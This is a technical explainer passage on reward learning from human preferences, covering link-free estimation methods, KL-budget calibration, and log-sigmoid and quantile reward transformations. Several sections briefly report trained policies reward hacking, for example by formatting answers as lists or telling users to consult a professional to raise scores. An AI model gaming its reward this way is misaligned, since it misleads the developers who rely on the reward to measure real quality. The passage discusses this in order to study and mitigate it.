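This is Cauchy's functional equation. If it holds for all gaps in a range, then splitting a gap u into k equal parts gives T(u/k) = T(u)/k, and adding j of these parts gives T(ju/k) = (j/k)·T(u). T is therefore proportional to the gap at every rational fraction of u and, because T is increasing, at every point in between. The true reward must then equal the fitted one times a positive scale, which is the same for all prompts, plus a constant for each prompt. Knowing the reward up to this scale and these constants is enough to optimize a policy under a KL budget.

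Three responses to one prompt are not enough, because the equation then holds for only one u and one v. With true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the across-pair order shows only that the upper gap is larger than the lower one. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2.1 would fit the three probabilities with a suitable link, and so would 0, 1 and 100. Adding a fourth response with a true reward of 2 determines the ratio of the two gaps. Annotators now choose the better response equally often in all three neighboring pairs, so the three neighboring gaps must be equal. The gap between the original middle and best responses is made up of two of these, so it is twice the gap between the worst and the middle.

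Real data rarely contain exactly equal steps, so Kallus instead requires varied comparisons. For every candidate reward, whenever gaps u and u + v are both within its range and v is sufficiently small, some prompt must have three responses separated by u and v. All three pairs of these responses must be able to appear in the data. Prompts with only two possible responses never meet this condition. A dataset with one comparison per prompt can come from a distribution that meets it, but the network then has to connect the three gaps by generalizing across similar prompts.

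Kallus also mentions fixing the gaps by assuming their distribution over the comparisons. This works because an increasing function that only rescales that distribution must multiply every gap by the same constant. But a developer is unlikely to know the distribution any better than the link.

### Three losses that do not assume a link

Kallus develops three methods, together called semiparametric preference optimization. They train the policy directly through DPO's implicit reward, although the same losses could fit a separate reward model. For each comparison, the fitted gap is the implicit reward of the first response minus that of the second, and the label is 1 if the annotator chose the first. The order of the two responses is random. After training, the developer sets β to meet the KL budget.

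Profiled SPO (PSPO) finds the best link for each candidate reward by sorting the comparisons by fitted gap and finding the non-decreasing probabilities that make the labels most likely. This is isotonic regression, which a simple algorithm solves exactly by averaging neighboring groups whenever the earlier group has a larger share of ones. If six comparisons, sorted by gap, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1, and the total log loss is 1.91. A reward that put the same labels in the order 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 would have a loss of zero.

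The PSPO loss depends only on the order of the gaps, so it stays constant until two comparisons swap places and then jumps. Its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so gradient descent can't minimize it. In practice, Kallus alternates between fitting the link and taking gradient steps with the link held fixed. Kallus proves that the exact version recovers the right gaps, up to scale, as data accumulate, but doesn't give a rate. The proof assumes that the candidate rewards have limited complexity, since a network that could sort any labels perfectly would learn nothing from them.

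Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) estimates the link by local averaging. For a comparison with a fitted gap of 0.8, it computes the share of other comparisons with gaps near 0.8 in which annotators chose the first response, giving more weight to closer gaps. It uses this share as the predicted probability in the log loss. Kallus constructs the loss so that a small error in the estimated link has no first-order effect on the reward. If the true link is smooth enough, the error from estimating it shrinks faster than the error from learning the reward.

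The averaged curve doesn't have to be increasing, so a reward and its negative have the same OSPO loss. A developer who overlooked this might train a policy to produce the worst responses. Kallus determines the sign after training by checking whether the first response is chosen more often when the fitted gap is larger.

Ranking SPO (RSPO) fits a reward by ranking comparisons. The fitted gap should usually be larger in a comparison that the first response won than in one that the first response lost. RSPO maximizes the share of such pairs of comparisons for which this holds, called the area under the curve (AUC). No reward has a higher AUC than the true one, and under the richness condition only rewards whose gaps are correct up to scale can match it.

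For a symmetric link, the rule simplifies to s_i + s_j > 0, where s_i is the fitted reward gap, chosen minus rejected, in comparison i. Comparison i has a gap of s_i when written with the chosen response first, and comparison j has a gap of −s_j when written with the chosen response second, so the order is right if s_i > −s_j. The sum is always positive when the reward ranks the chosen response higher in both comparisons. When it ranks the rejected response higher in one, the sum is positive only if the other gap is larger in magnitude. A reward therefore scores well if its disagreements with annotators fall on pairs with small gaps, where annotators are most likely to disagree with each other.

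The right-or-wrong count has no useful gradient, so Kallus replaces it with the logistic loss and obtains pairs-of-pairs DPO (PoP-DPO):

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−s_i)), averaged over comparisons |
| PoP-DPO | log(1 + e^(−(s_i + s_j))), averaged over pairs of comparisons |

The guarantees for OSPO and exact RSPO depend on how complex the candidate rewards are. For a simple class of rewards, the error in the reward, after the best choice of scale and constants, shrinks at the rate √(log n/n) for both methods, where n is the number of comparisons. For one much richer class, Kallus's bounds shrink roughly like n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO. Halving these bounds takes about 16 times as much data for OSPO and about 4,096 times as much for RSPO.

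These rates need a stronger form of the identification condition. If any curve predicts the true gaps from the fitted ones almost perfectly, a straight line must do so almost as well. Kallus also assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy. Otherwise, the three methods may lead to different approximations, none guaranteed to be close to the best policy.

### The price of a logistic surrogate

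Kallus warns that the RSPO theorem covers the exact count but not PoP-DPO. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) partly addresses this limitation. Agarwal studies how well a score ranks positive items above negative ones. For reward models, an item is a comparison, its score is the fitted gap, and it is positive if the annotator chose the first response.

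Agarwal calls a proper loss strongly proper with constant λ if, when the true probability is η, the expected loss from predicting p is at least (λ/2)·(η − p)² higher than from predicting η. The constant is 4 for the logistic and exponential losses. It is 8 for the squared loss (1 − z)² with gaps limited to between −1 and 1.

As with the log loss earlier, a small excess loss then limits the error in the probabilities. If the average excess is ε, the mean absolute error is at most √(2ε/λ). The shortfall in AUC is at most this error divided by q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of positive items.

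Because the order of responses is random, q is 1/2, so for the logistic loss the AUC falls short by at most 2.83·√ε. If the excess loss ε is 0.0002, the shortfall is at most four percentage points. This version of the bound applies to a loss on single comparisons, such as DPO's. For a logistic loss on pairs of items, Agarwal cites an earlier bound of √(2ε).

Kallus proves that, near the optimum, the AUC shortfall is at least a constant times the squared error in the reward gaps. Combining the two results bounds the reward error at order ε^(1/4), so halving the bound requires making the excess loss ε 16 times smaller. Kallus describes this rate as a conservative worst case that can improve when few pairs are nearly tied.

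PoP-DPO has a more serious limitation when the link isn't logistic. Agarwal measures the excess loss against the best score that any function could give each comparison. For PoP-DPO, as for DPO, that score is the pair's log-odds, which a reward model usually can't match for every pair when annotators follow the normal link. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the logistic loss stayed at least 0.0004 above its unrestricted minimum. The bound then allows an AUC shortfall of 5.7 percentage points for DPO, however much data the developer collects. PoP-DPO has the same problem, so it only partly removes the dependence on a logistic link.

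### Why counting correct choices isn't enough

A developer could try to avoid the link more simply by choosing the reward that agrees with the most annotator choices. This is Manski's maximum score estimator from the 1970s. It assumes only that the noise in each comparison has a median of zero, so that annotators choose the better response more than half the time. *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) notes that the form of the noise can be unknown and can differ between observations.

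This tolerance helps when some prompts are harder to judge than others. Suppose the true gap is 1 for both an arithmetic prompt and a poetry prompt, but annotators' noise is 2.5 times as large for poetry. Under a logistic link, they choose the better answer 73% of the time for arithmetic and 60% for poetry. A method that relies on the across-pair order would estimate a smaller gap for poetry, and the optimized policy would improve its poems too little. Maximum score is unaffected because both percentages are above 50%.

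In exchange, it loses all information about how far a probability is from 1/2, so the true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 get the same score as distorted rewards of 0, 2.9 and 3. According to *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026), it even discards the information in a probability of exactly 1/2. Such a probability shows that the reward gap is zero, but the expected number of correct choices is then the same whatever the sign of the fitted gap.

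Maximum score can still recover a linear reward up to scale. Suppose the true reward is a response's accuracy plus 2 times its clarity, and another reward gives clarity a weight of 2.1. The two rewards rank a pair of responses differently if one response is 2.05 points less accurate but one point clearer than the other. With enough such near-ties, the signs of the reward differences alone determine the weight. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) reports Manski's conditions for this, which are that the features must not be redundant and at least one continuous feature must vary widely.

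A neural network is too flexible for this argument. It can raise the reward of one response without changing any other, and if the increase is too small to change the ranking, the sign of every reward difference stays the same. Kallus therefore doubts that maximum score can identify rewards up to scale in classes much broader than linear ones. Maximum score can still find a reward that ranks each pair correctly, which Kallus considers useful even though the resulting policy may not be the best one.

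Maximum score also converges slowly. *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020) recalls that, for linear models, its error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data. Ranking pairs against pairs achieves n^(−1/2) in the same setting, so halving the error takes only four times as much. Kallus attributes the difference to the number of thresholds. Maximum score checks only whether a gap is above zero, while the AUC compares each gap with many others, and averaging over them smooths out the jumps.

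Horowitz's smoothed version replaces the right-or-wrong count with a gradual curve that gets steeper as the sample grows, and it converges faster than n^(−1/3). If the curve is logistic and its steepness is fixed, the result is the sigmoid loss from the previous section.

### Tests with simulated annotators

Kallus tested the three methods with simulated annotators whose link has the form

F(u) = ½·σ(4(u − s)) + ½·σ(4(u + s)).

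In effect, half of the choices carry a bias of s against the first response and the other half a bias of s in its favor. At s = 0 the link is logistic. At s = 1.5 it is nearly flat around zero and then rises steeply:

| True gap | Preference probability, s = 0 | Preference probability, s = 1.5 | Log-odds, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 50.9% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 56.0% | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 1.10 |
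| 2 | 99.97% | 94.0% | 2.76 |

Fitting each pair separately with the logistic loss would make a gap of 2 look more than 11 times as large as a gap of 1. This mismatch is far worse than the one caused by confusing the normal and logistic links.

In the first test, each prompt was a list of 20 random numbers, and the policy chose among 10 actions. The reference policy chose each action equally often. A randomly generated neural network defined the true reward. Kallus trained on 1,000 comparisons, repeated the test 1,000 times and measured the average true reward at a KL budget of 0.2.

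All methods did well at s = 0. DPO got worse as s grew. PoP-DPO, which stood in for RSPO, tolerated small departures from the logistic link but declined for larger ones, as expected from its log-odds target. PSPO got a lower reward than OSPO but was almost unaffected by s. Its slight decline came from the flat part of the link, where labels contain little information about small gaps. OSPO did best at every value of s, so estimating the link did not hurt it even at s = 0, where DPO's logistic link was correct.

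The setting favored all three methods because the trained network had the same architecture as the one that defined the reward, every pair of actions could appear, and the same link function applied to every comparison. The test shows that the methods can work when their assumptions hold, but it did not include annotators whose noise varies by prompt.

The second test used a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, lightly fine-tuned on responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Scores from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, served as the true rewards, and a less steep version of the shifted link turned the difference in reward between the two responses into a simulated choice. Kallus ran each method four times and compared the average rewards at a KL budget of 0.5.

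The methods performed similarly when the link was logistic, but DPO fell behind as the link moved away from that form. PoP-DPO was the most stable of the three alternatives, while OSPO and PSPO were noisier. Kallus advises reading these results "qualitatively" because the experiment is small. Each run made only 25 parameter updates of 16 comparisons, and the evaluation used 64 prompts from the same set as the training data. Kallus also mixed 5% of a logistic link into OSPO and PSPO to stabilize training, so both still relied partly on that link.

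PoP-DPO is the easiest method to try because it changes only how a training batch enters the DPO loss. OSPO is in principle a better choice when the link is far from logistic, but its advantage has so far appeared only in the small synthetic problem. Kallus also suggests fitting a first reward, estimating the link from its gaps, and then refitting the reward with that link held fixed. This procedure is simpler, but nobody has yet analyzed it for this purpose.

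### Improving a policy without estimating gaps or a link

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid both the reward model and the link. Their method also covers tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot, where annotators compare whole sequences of actions. It repeats four operations:

1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Generate N pairs of batches, each pair with one batch of D sequences from the old policy and one from the changed policy.
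3. Ask annotators which batch in each pair is better, and take a majority vote.
4. Move the parameters in the random direction if the changed policy won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

For a small change, the difference in expected reward is roughly the size of the change times the slope of the expected reward in that direction. The sign of the difference shows whether moving in that direction increases the expected reward. Over many random directions, the steps follow the gradient on average, and the method needs only the sign of each difference.

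A vote on single responses can get this sign wrong. Suppose the old policy's responses always have a reward of 1, while the changed policy's have a reward of 3 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. The changed policy has the higher average reward, 1.2 against 1. Annotators who compare one response from each policy prefer the changed policy's response 51.4% of the time under Bradley–Terry, but only 48.6% of the time under the normal link. Under the normal link, collecting more votes therefore makes the wrong decision more likely.

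Zhang and Ying deal with this by assuming that annotators compare the average rewards of the two batches. In large batches, these averages are close to the policies' expected rewards, so the vote favors the better policy under any link in their class. The smallest difference that annotators can reliably detect shrinks roughly as 1/√D. But the annotators have to weigh large gains against small losses themselves, and Zhang and Ying concede that people may not judge the average of a large batch accurately.

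They prove that the method approaches a stationary policy, one that no small change improves to first order. This need not be the best policy. The bound on the remaining gradient is proportional to

√d·(√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0)·N^(1/4)) + √ε_D),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters, H the number of steps in a sequence, T the number of updates and ε_D the smallest detectable difference. The slope F′(0) of the link at zero matters because the two policies are always similar. In Kallus's synthetic link, the slope falls from 1 at s = 0 to about 0.01 at s = 1.5, which makes the middle term ten times as large.

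Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with one comparison per update and 50 random seeds. The simulated annotators followed either a logistic link or a linear one, and the competing methods that need a link always used the logistic one. ZPG, an earlier method by Zhang and Ying, also makes random changes but uses the inverse link to estimate the size of each improvement. The table gives the average final return.

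| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

With the wrong link, ZPG's score fell by 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by fewer than 50 on each. ZPG's drops were moderate because the wrong link changes the length of its steps but not their direction. The reward model scored poorly even with the right link, so its low scores are weak evidence about how much a mismatch hurts performance.

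These policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. For a language model with 600 million parameters, √d is about 24,500, and every update needs new comparisons, so the guarantee offers little help at that size. Sign-SZPO also maximizes expected reward without a KL penalty. A developer can't just add one, because they would need the size of an improvement to weigh it against β times the divergence, and the vote gives only its sign. They could stop training when the policy reaches a KL budget, but Zhang and Ying's theorem doesn't show that the resulting policy is the best one within the budget.

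## Set the penalty strength and decide whether to transform the reward

If the data determine a reward only up to scale, no penalty strength β is a natural choice. With a β of 1, the policy barely moves from the reference policy when reward gaps are around 0.01, and the penalty barely restrains it when they are around 100. A developer can instead set a KL budget and search for the β that meets it. The developer separately decides whether to optimize the fitted reward itself or an increasing function of it.

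### Search for β on held-out prompts

Kallus fits the reward first and then chooses β, using m prompts that were not used in training and no new labels. For each trial value of β, the developer averages the optimized policy's divergence from the reference policy over these prompts. β is too small if the average is above the budget κ and too large if it is below.

This works because the divergence never increases with β. Write t = 1/β and let π_t be the optimal policy, which is proportional to π_ref·exp(t·r). Its divergence is t·E_{π_t}[r] − log Z(t), and the derivative with respect to t is

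t·Var_{π_t}(r),

which is never negative. The developer can therefore keep halving the range of candidate values until the average matches κ.

Kallus compares the resulting policy with the one that would meet the budget exactly over all prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average difference in their response probabilities is at most

(c/v)·√(log(m/δ)/m),

where c is a constant and v is the average variance of the reward within a prompt under the reference policy. Apart from the logarithm, four times as many prompts halve the error. The bound is weak when v is small, because a reward that hardly varies within prompts hardly determines β. The calibration error adds to the error from learning the reward. Kallus notes that developers can reuse the training prompts in practice, since the search fits only one number.

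For a language model, the divergence is hard to compute. One can estimate it by sampling responses from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, the optimal policy's divergence κ is 1/(2β²), and the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean is exp(2κ) − 1. This ratio is 1.7 for a divergence budget of 0.5 but about 22,000 for a budget of 5. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that a usable estimate of Z at β = 0.1 would take about 10^40 samples. Reweighting is therefore practical only for small budgets.

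After direct training, as in DPO, an approximation that takes less compute lets the developer try many values of β without retraining. The policy for a new β is proportional to π_ref^(1 − 1/β)·π_θ^(1/β), where π_θ is the trained policy. Kallus approximates it one token at a time by mixing the two models' logits, the scores that they turn into next-token probabilities, with weights 1 − 1/β and 1/β. The approximation ignores how each token changes the total probability of the possible continuations, so it works best when the trained policy stays close to the reference policy.

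The search doesn't tell the developer how large the budget should be. To choose it, the developer needs a judge other than the reward model, because the reward model's score keeps rising as the budget grows. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in which raising the penalty strength from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate.

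### Why the search can't correct curvature

If every reward doubles, the search doubles β and returns the same policy. It can't do the same for a curved transformation, and for small budgets the resulting loss has a simple form. Suppose the developer optimizes a learned reward g while the true reward is r. When β is large, π is close to π_ref·(1 + (g − ḡ)/β), where ḡ is the mean of g under the reference policy. The divergence is then about Var(g)/(2β²), so a budget of κ requires β = sd(g)/√(2κ). The gain in expected true reward is Cov(r, g)/β, which equals

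ρ·sd(r)·√(2κ),

where ρ is the correlation between the learned and true rewards under the reference policy. The true reward has a correlation of 1 with itself, so ρ is the share of the possible gain that the developer obtains.

In the earlier example with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and distorted rewards of 0, 2.9 and 3, ρ is 0.77. Changing β can't raise it, because rescaling a variable doesn't change its correlations. At larger budgets the share no longer equals ρ. It is 68% at a budget of 0.31 and 93% at 0.57, where both policies already give the best response most of the time.

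### The log-sigmoid transformation

A developer may not want to maximize the reward even when its gaps are correct. Under Bradley–Terry, raising the chance of beating a fixed comparison response from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the reward. Raising it from 50% to 91% adds the same amount, although users would probably notice the second improvement much more.

Wang and colleagues start from a different goal, which is to sample responses that are good enough. They call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen comparison response, whose reward is r_ref. Sampling from the reference policy and keeping only good responses gives

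π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·P(good | a).

To adjust the strength of the selection, they raise the probability to the power 1/β. The closed-form solution for a reward u is proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(u(a)/β), so the two policies match if u(a) = log P(good | a). Under Bradley–Terry, this is

u(a) = log σ(r(a) − r_ref).

At β = 1, optimizing u multiplies the odds between two responses by the ratio of their probabilities of winning, while optimizing the raw reward multiplies them by the ratio of their odds of winning. For the step from 99% to 99.9%, these ratios are the earlier factors of 1.01 for u and 10 (999/99) for the raw reward. The two methods differ much less for poor responses, where moving from 1% to 10% gives a factor of 10 with u and 11 with the raw reward. The transformation therefore hardly changes the reward below the comparison response and flattens it above.

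In the blue-sky example with B as the comparison response, the raw reward at β = 1 gives a policy that produces A 40.5% of the time, B 36.9% and C 22.6%. The transformed reward reaches the same divergence at β = 0.56, and its policy produces A 38.8% of the time, B 39.4% and C 21.8%. This second policy produces the wrong answer slightly less often, but it no longer favors the best answer over the merely correct one.

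If the comparison response is too good, the transformation does almost nothing, because log σ is nearly a straight line far below zero. If it is too poor, almost every response counts as good and training stops improving them. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues use variants of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sample 64 responses to each training prompt and fit a model that predicts the 85th percentile of their rewards.

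The comparison response also removes the arbitrary constant that each prompt's rewards contain. When Wang and colleagues applied log σ without subtracting r_ref, performance fell below that of the raw reward. Subtracting r_ref without applying log σ changed nothing, as expected.

### Evidence for flattening high rewards

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 220 million parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO for 20,000 steps at each of several penalty strengths to compare policies at similar divergences. The transformed reward gave a higher win rate at every divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model.

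The larger reward model's results are less convincing than the PaLM 2 judge's. The reward model was trained on the same comparisons, and it counted a response as a helpfulness win if the response scored above the 85th percentile of ordinary responses, which is close to the target that the transformed reward sets. The PaLM 2 judge compared each response with an ordinary one.

Differences in the responses may explain why the transformation helped. At similar divergences, policies trained on the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very low rewards and fewer with very high ones. They also less often formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, two shortcuts that raised the reward without improving the answer.

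*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* supports the same general shape. In its PPO experiments, lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect to strengthening the KL penalty. Several sigmoid-like functions gave higher win rates when centered so that training started at their steepest point. A function that rose slowly at first and then flattened abruptly led to low win rates early in training and reward hacking later. These functions are design choices rather than estimates of a probability, so only the experiments support them.

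### The log-sigmoid formula needs correct gaps

The log-sigmoid transformation makes sense only if σ(r(a) − r_ref) is the probability that annotators prefer the response. This requires a strictly proper loss and a link function that matches the annotators'. If annotators follow the normal link and the developer has built it into the loss, the correct transformation is log Φ(r(a) − r_ref).

With log σ, even the scale of the reward matters. The exponential loss halves the reward gaps, and a KL budget corrects for this if the developer optimizes the raw reward. If the developer applies log σ first, the halved gaps turn a win probability of 99% into 91% and one of 99.9% into 97%. The factor between the two responses at β = 1 then rises from 1.01 to 1.07, and no β restores the intended policy for all responses. A developer who has only an order-preserving reward can still apply log σ, but the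 point at which the reward flattens then has no particular meaning.

### Adding several rewards

Developers often have separate rewards for properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and usually combine them in a weighted sum. This lets a very high score on one property make up for a poor score on another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the comparison response 90% of the time on each property, while another beats it 45% of the time on the first property and 99% on the second. The raw rewards add up to 4.39 for both responses, so optimization doesn't change the odds between them.

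If the judgments on the two properties are independent, the probability that a response is good on both is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is the sum of the transformed rewards:

u(a) = Σ_i log σ(r_i(a) − r_ref,i).

The first response is good on both properties with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.45. At β = 1, optimization therefore multiplies the odds of the first, balanced response over the second by 1.8.

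Wang and colleagues assume independence for a given prompt and response, so helpful responses may still tend to be less harmless overall. The assumption fails if two reward models partly measure the same property. If both measure exactly the same thing, the sum squares the probability, and the factor between a response at 50% and one at 90% becomes 3.2 instead of 1.8.

This transformation never changes which response best-of-n sampling selects when there is a single reward, but it can when two rewards are transformed and then added. Wang and colleagues tested PPO and best-of-n with up to 191 responses, and counted a win when a response exceeded the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. With both methods, the sum of transformed rewards beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards. With PPO, the advantage became much larger at high divergence, where the raw rewards led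 to reward hacking.

GRPO raises a related problem because it usually adds the rewards first and then normalizes the total within each group of responses. Suppose two groups have two responses each. In the first group, one response beats the other by one point on only one of two rewards. In the second, one response beats the other by one point on both. After GRPO divides by the sample standard deviation, the values are −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups. *GDPO* (2026) instead normalizes each reward separately before adding, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second group. In a tool-calling task, this improved training on both the format and the correctness of the calls. But GDPO still adds the normalized rewards, so a high value on one can offset a low value on another.

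### Replacing the reward by its quantile

A developer who doesn't trust the reward gaps can use a transformation that needs only the order. The quantile of a response is the probability that a random response from the reference policy has a reward no higher:

q(a) = P(r(b) ≤ r(a)), with b drawn from π_ref.

Except for the treatment of ties, this is the calibrated reward from *InfAlign*, whose optimum maximizes the win rate minus the KL penalty.

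Applying a strictly increasing function h to the reward leaves the quantile unchanged, because r(b) ≤ r(a) exactly when h(r(b)) ≤ h(r(a)). Both conditions hold for the same responses b, so they have the same probability.

If rewards are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, the quantiles of responses from the reference policy are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This holds for every prompt, reward model and reference policy. The normalizing constant for the quantile reward is therefore

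Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β·(exp(1/β) − 1).

Balashankar and colleagues use this uniformity to derive the win rate and KL divergence of the optimal policy from β alone. At β = 0.2 the divergence is 0.65, and at β = 0.1 it is 1.30. A developer who can optimize the quantile reward exactly can therefore calculate the β that meets a KL budget without searching on held-out prompts.

### Best-of-n as an exact KL-regularized optimum

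Quantiles also show exactly what best-of-n sampling optimizes. The best of n responses has a quantile of at most q only if all n do, which has probability q^n when rewards are continuous. The derivative of q^n is n·q^(n−1), so best-of-n multiplies the probability density of response a by this factor:

π_BoN(a) = n·π_ref(a)·q(a)^(n−1) = n·π_ref(a)·exp((n − 1)·log q(a)).

This is the closed-form policy for the reward log q(a) with β = 1/(n − 1). In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out that the logarithm puts more weight on avoiding bad responses than on finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds as much reward as moving from the 50th to the 100th.

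They use the result to train a policy that imitates best-of-n, so that each query needs only one response. This is difficult when n is large because the power n − 1 magnifies errors in the quantiles. They therefore imitate best-of-2 repeatedly, starting each round from an updated policy. Five exact rounds would equal best-of-32. In experiments with Gemma models, the method achieved a better trade-off between reward and divergence than standard reinforcement learning. They conjecture that ignoring reward sizes also makes the method more robust to reward hacking.

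Best-of-n maximizes the expected log-quantile minus its penalty, not the win rate. But the formulas for continuous rewards show that it comes very close to the highest win rate possible at the same divergence, which the plain quantile reward achieves:

| n | β for the log-quantile | Divergence | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
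| 4 | 1/3 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1/7 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 89.0% |

When individual responses have substantial probability, the formula needs a correction for repeated draws, which Sessa and colleagues also derive. Without it, A's share in the blue-sky example with n = 4 would be 48% instead of 59%. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes a case in which best-of-n's divergence never exceeds log 2 and its win rate never exceeds 75%, however large n is. Two equally likely responses produce exactly these limits.

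Best-of-n does less well if the developer cares about the expected raw reward. In one example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, best-of-n stays clearly below the best trade-off between reward and divergence until n reaches about 50. Soft best-of-n gets close to that trade-off with fewer responses, but only by using the gaps between rewards.

Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M, which limits the harm from responses that the reward model overrates. As N grows, this approaches sampling from the best 1/M of the reference policy's responses, so no response becomes more than M times as likely as it was under that policy. Their bound on the shortfall in win rate contains the term M·ε, where ε measures how often the learned and true rewards rank a pair differently. The corresponding term for best-of-n grows with n, whereas drawing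 more responses with their method only helps.

With a perfect reward, M = 4 gives a win rate of 87.5% for large N. Best-of-4 also makes no response more than four times as likely, but its win rate is 80%. However, M = 4 has a larger KL divergence, 1.39 instead of 0.64. A developer who worries mainly about rare responses that the reward model overrates may accept the larger divergence, while one with a strict KL limit should prefer best-of-n.

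### Experiments with quantile rewards

Balashankar and colleagues estimated the quantiles from 100 reference responses to each prompt. By their error bound, there is a 95% chance that every estimated quantile for a prompt is within 0.14 of the true one. They trained PaLM 2 models with PPO on the estimated quantiles and judged the results with a larger PaLM 2 reward model. The quantile reward traded off win rate against divergence better than the competing methods did on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as well on summarization.

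They also adapted the quantile reward to how a developer plans to use the model. If best-of-4 will select the final response, the policy should produce some excellent responses, even if others are poor, so they used exp(10q), which gives most weight to the top quantiles. This improved the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summarization over the best competing method. To defend against an attacker who tries repeatedly to get a harmful response, they used −exp(−10q), which penalizes the lowest quantiles most. This raised the win rate of the worst of several responses by up to 5%.

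The paper motivates the method with a plot of rewards against ranks for ten prompts. For most prompts, the rewards deviate from a straight line, which the paper calls miscalibration. But correct rewards would also deviate unless they happened to be evenly spaced, so the plot doesn't show that the reward gaps are wrong.

Matrenok and colleagues use the known normalizing constant for a simpler training method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO). DPO needs pairs because the unknown constant cancels only in a difference. QRPO can instead fit the policy to single responses, by minimizing the squared difference between

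β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) and q(a) − β·log Z.

At β = 0.1, β·log Z is about 0.77, so training initially raises the probability of responses above the 77th percentile and lowers the probability of the rest.

They compared QRPO with three other methods and trained 225 models with each. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for response length, and REBEL fits differences in implicit reward to differences in raw reward. The first four columns give the length-corrected win rate in percent on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat evaluation. The last column gives the percentage of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

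| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

The comparison with REBEL is the closest to a test of quantiles against raw reward gaps, and QRPO did better in every column. But the methods also differ in that REBEL learns from pairs and QRPO from single responses, so the quantiles may not be the reason. The chat models needed only one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference response, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the training response beats it, so the estimate is very noisy but correct on average.

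Replacing the quantile with its logarithm slightly reduced performance in preliminary tests. Matrenok and colleagues also warn that quantiles become less informative once the policy is much better than the reference policy, because nearly all its responses then rank near the top. They suggest updating the reference policy and recomputing the quantiles.

### What quantiles discard

A quantile can't show how much the rewards of a prompt's responses differ. Suppose one prompt has three equally likely responses with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has three with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The table gives the factor by which optimization at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the best response relative to the worst. The log-sigmoid row uses the middle response as the comparison.

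| Reward | Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 | Rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 22,026 | 2.7 |
| Log-sigmoid | 148 | 1.6 |
| Quantile | 786 | 786 |

For the second prompt, annotators who follow Bradley–Terry would choose the best response over the worst only 52.5% of the time. The quantile reward still multiplies the odds of the best response relative to the worst by 786, and if the reward model has the order wrong, the quantile reward favors the worse response just as strongly. If the reward gaps are trustworthy, a developer has good reason to keep them here. With an order-preserving loss, the narrow gaps may be an artifact of the loss, and quantiles at least avoid relying on them.

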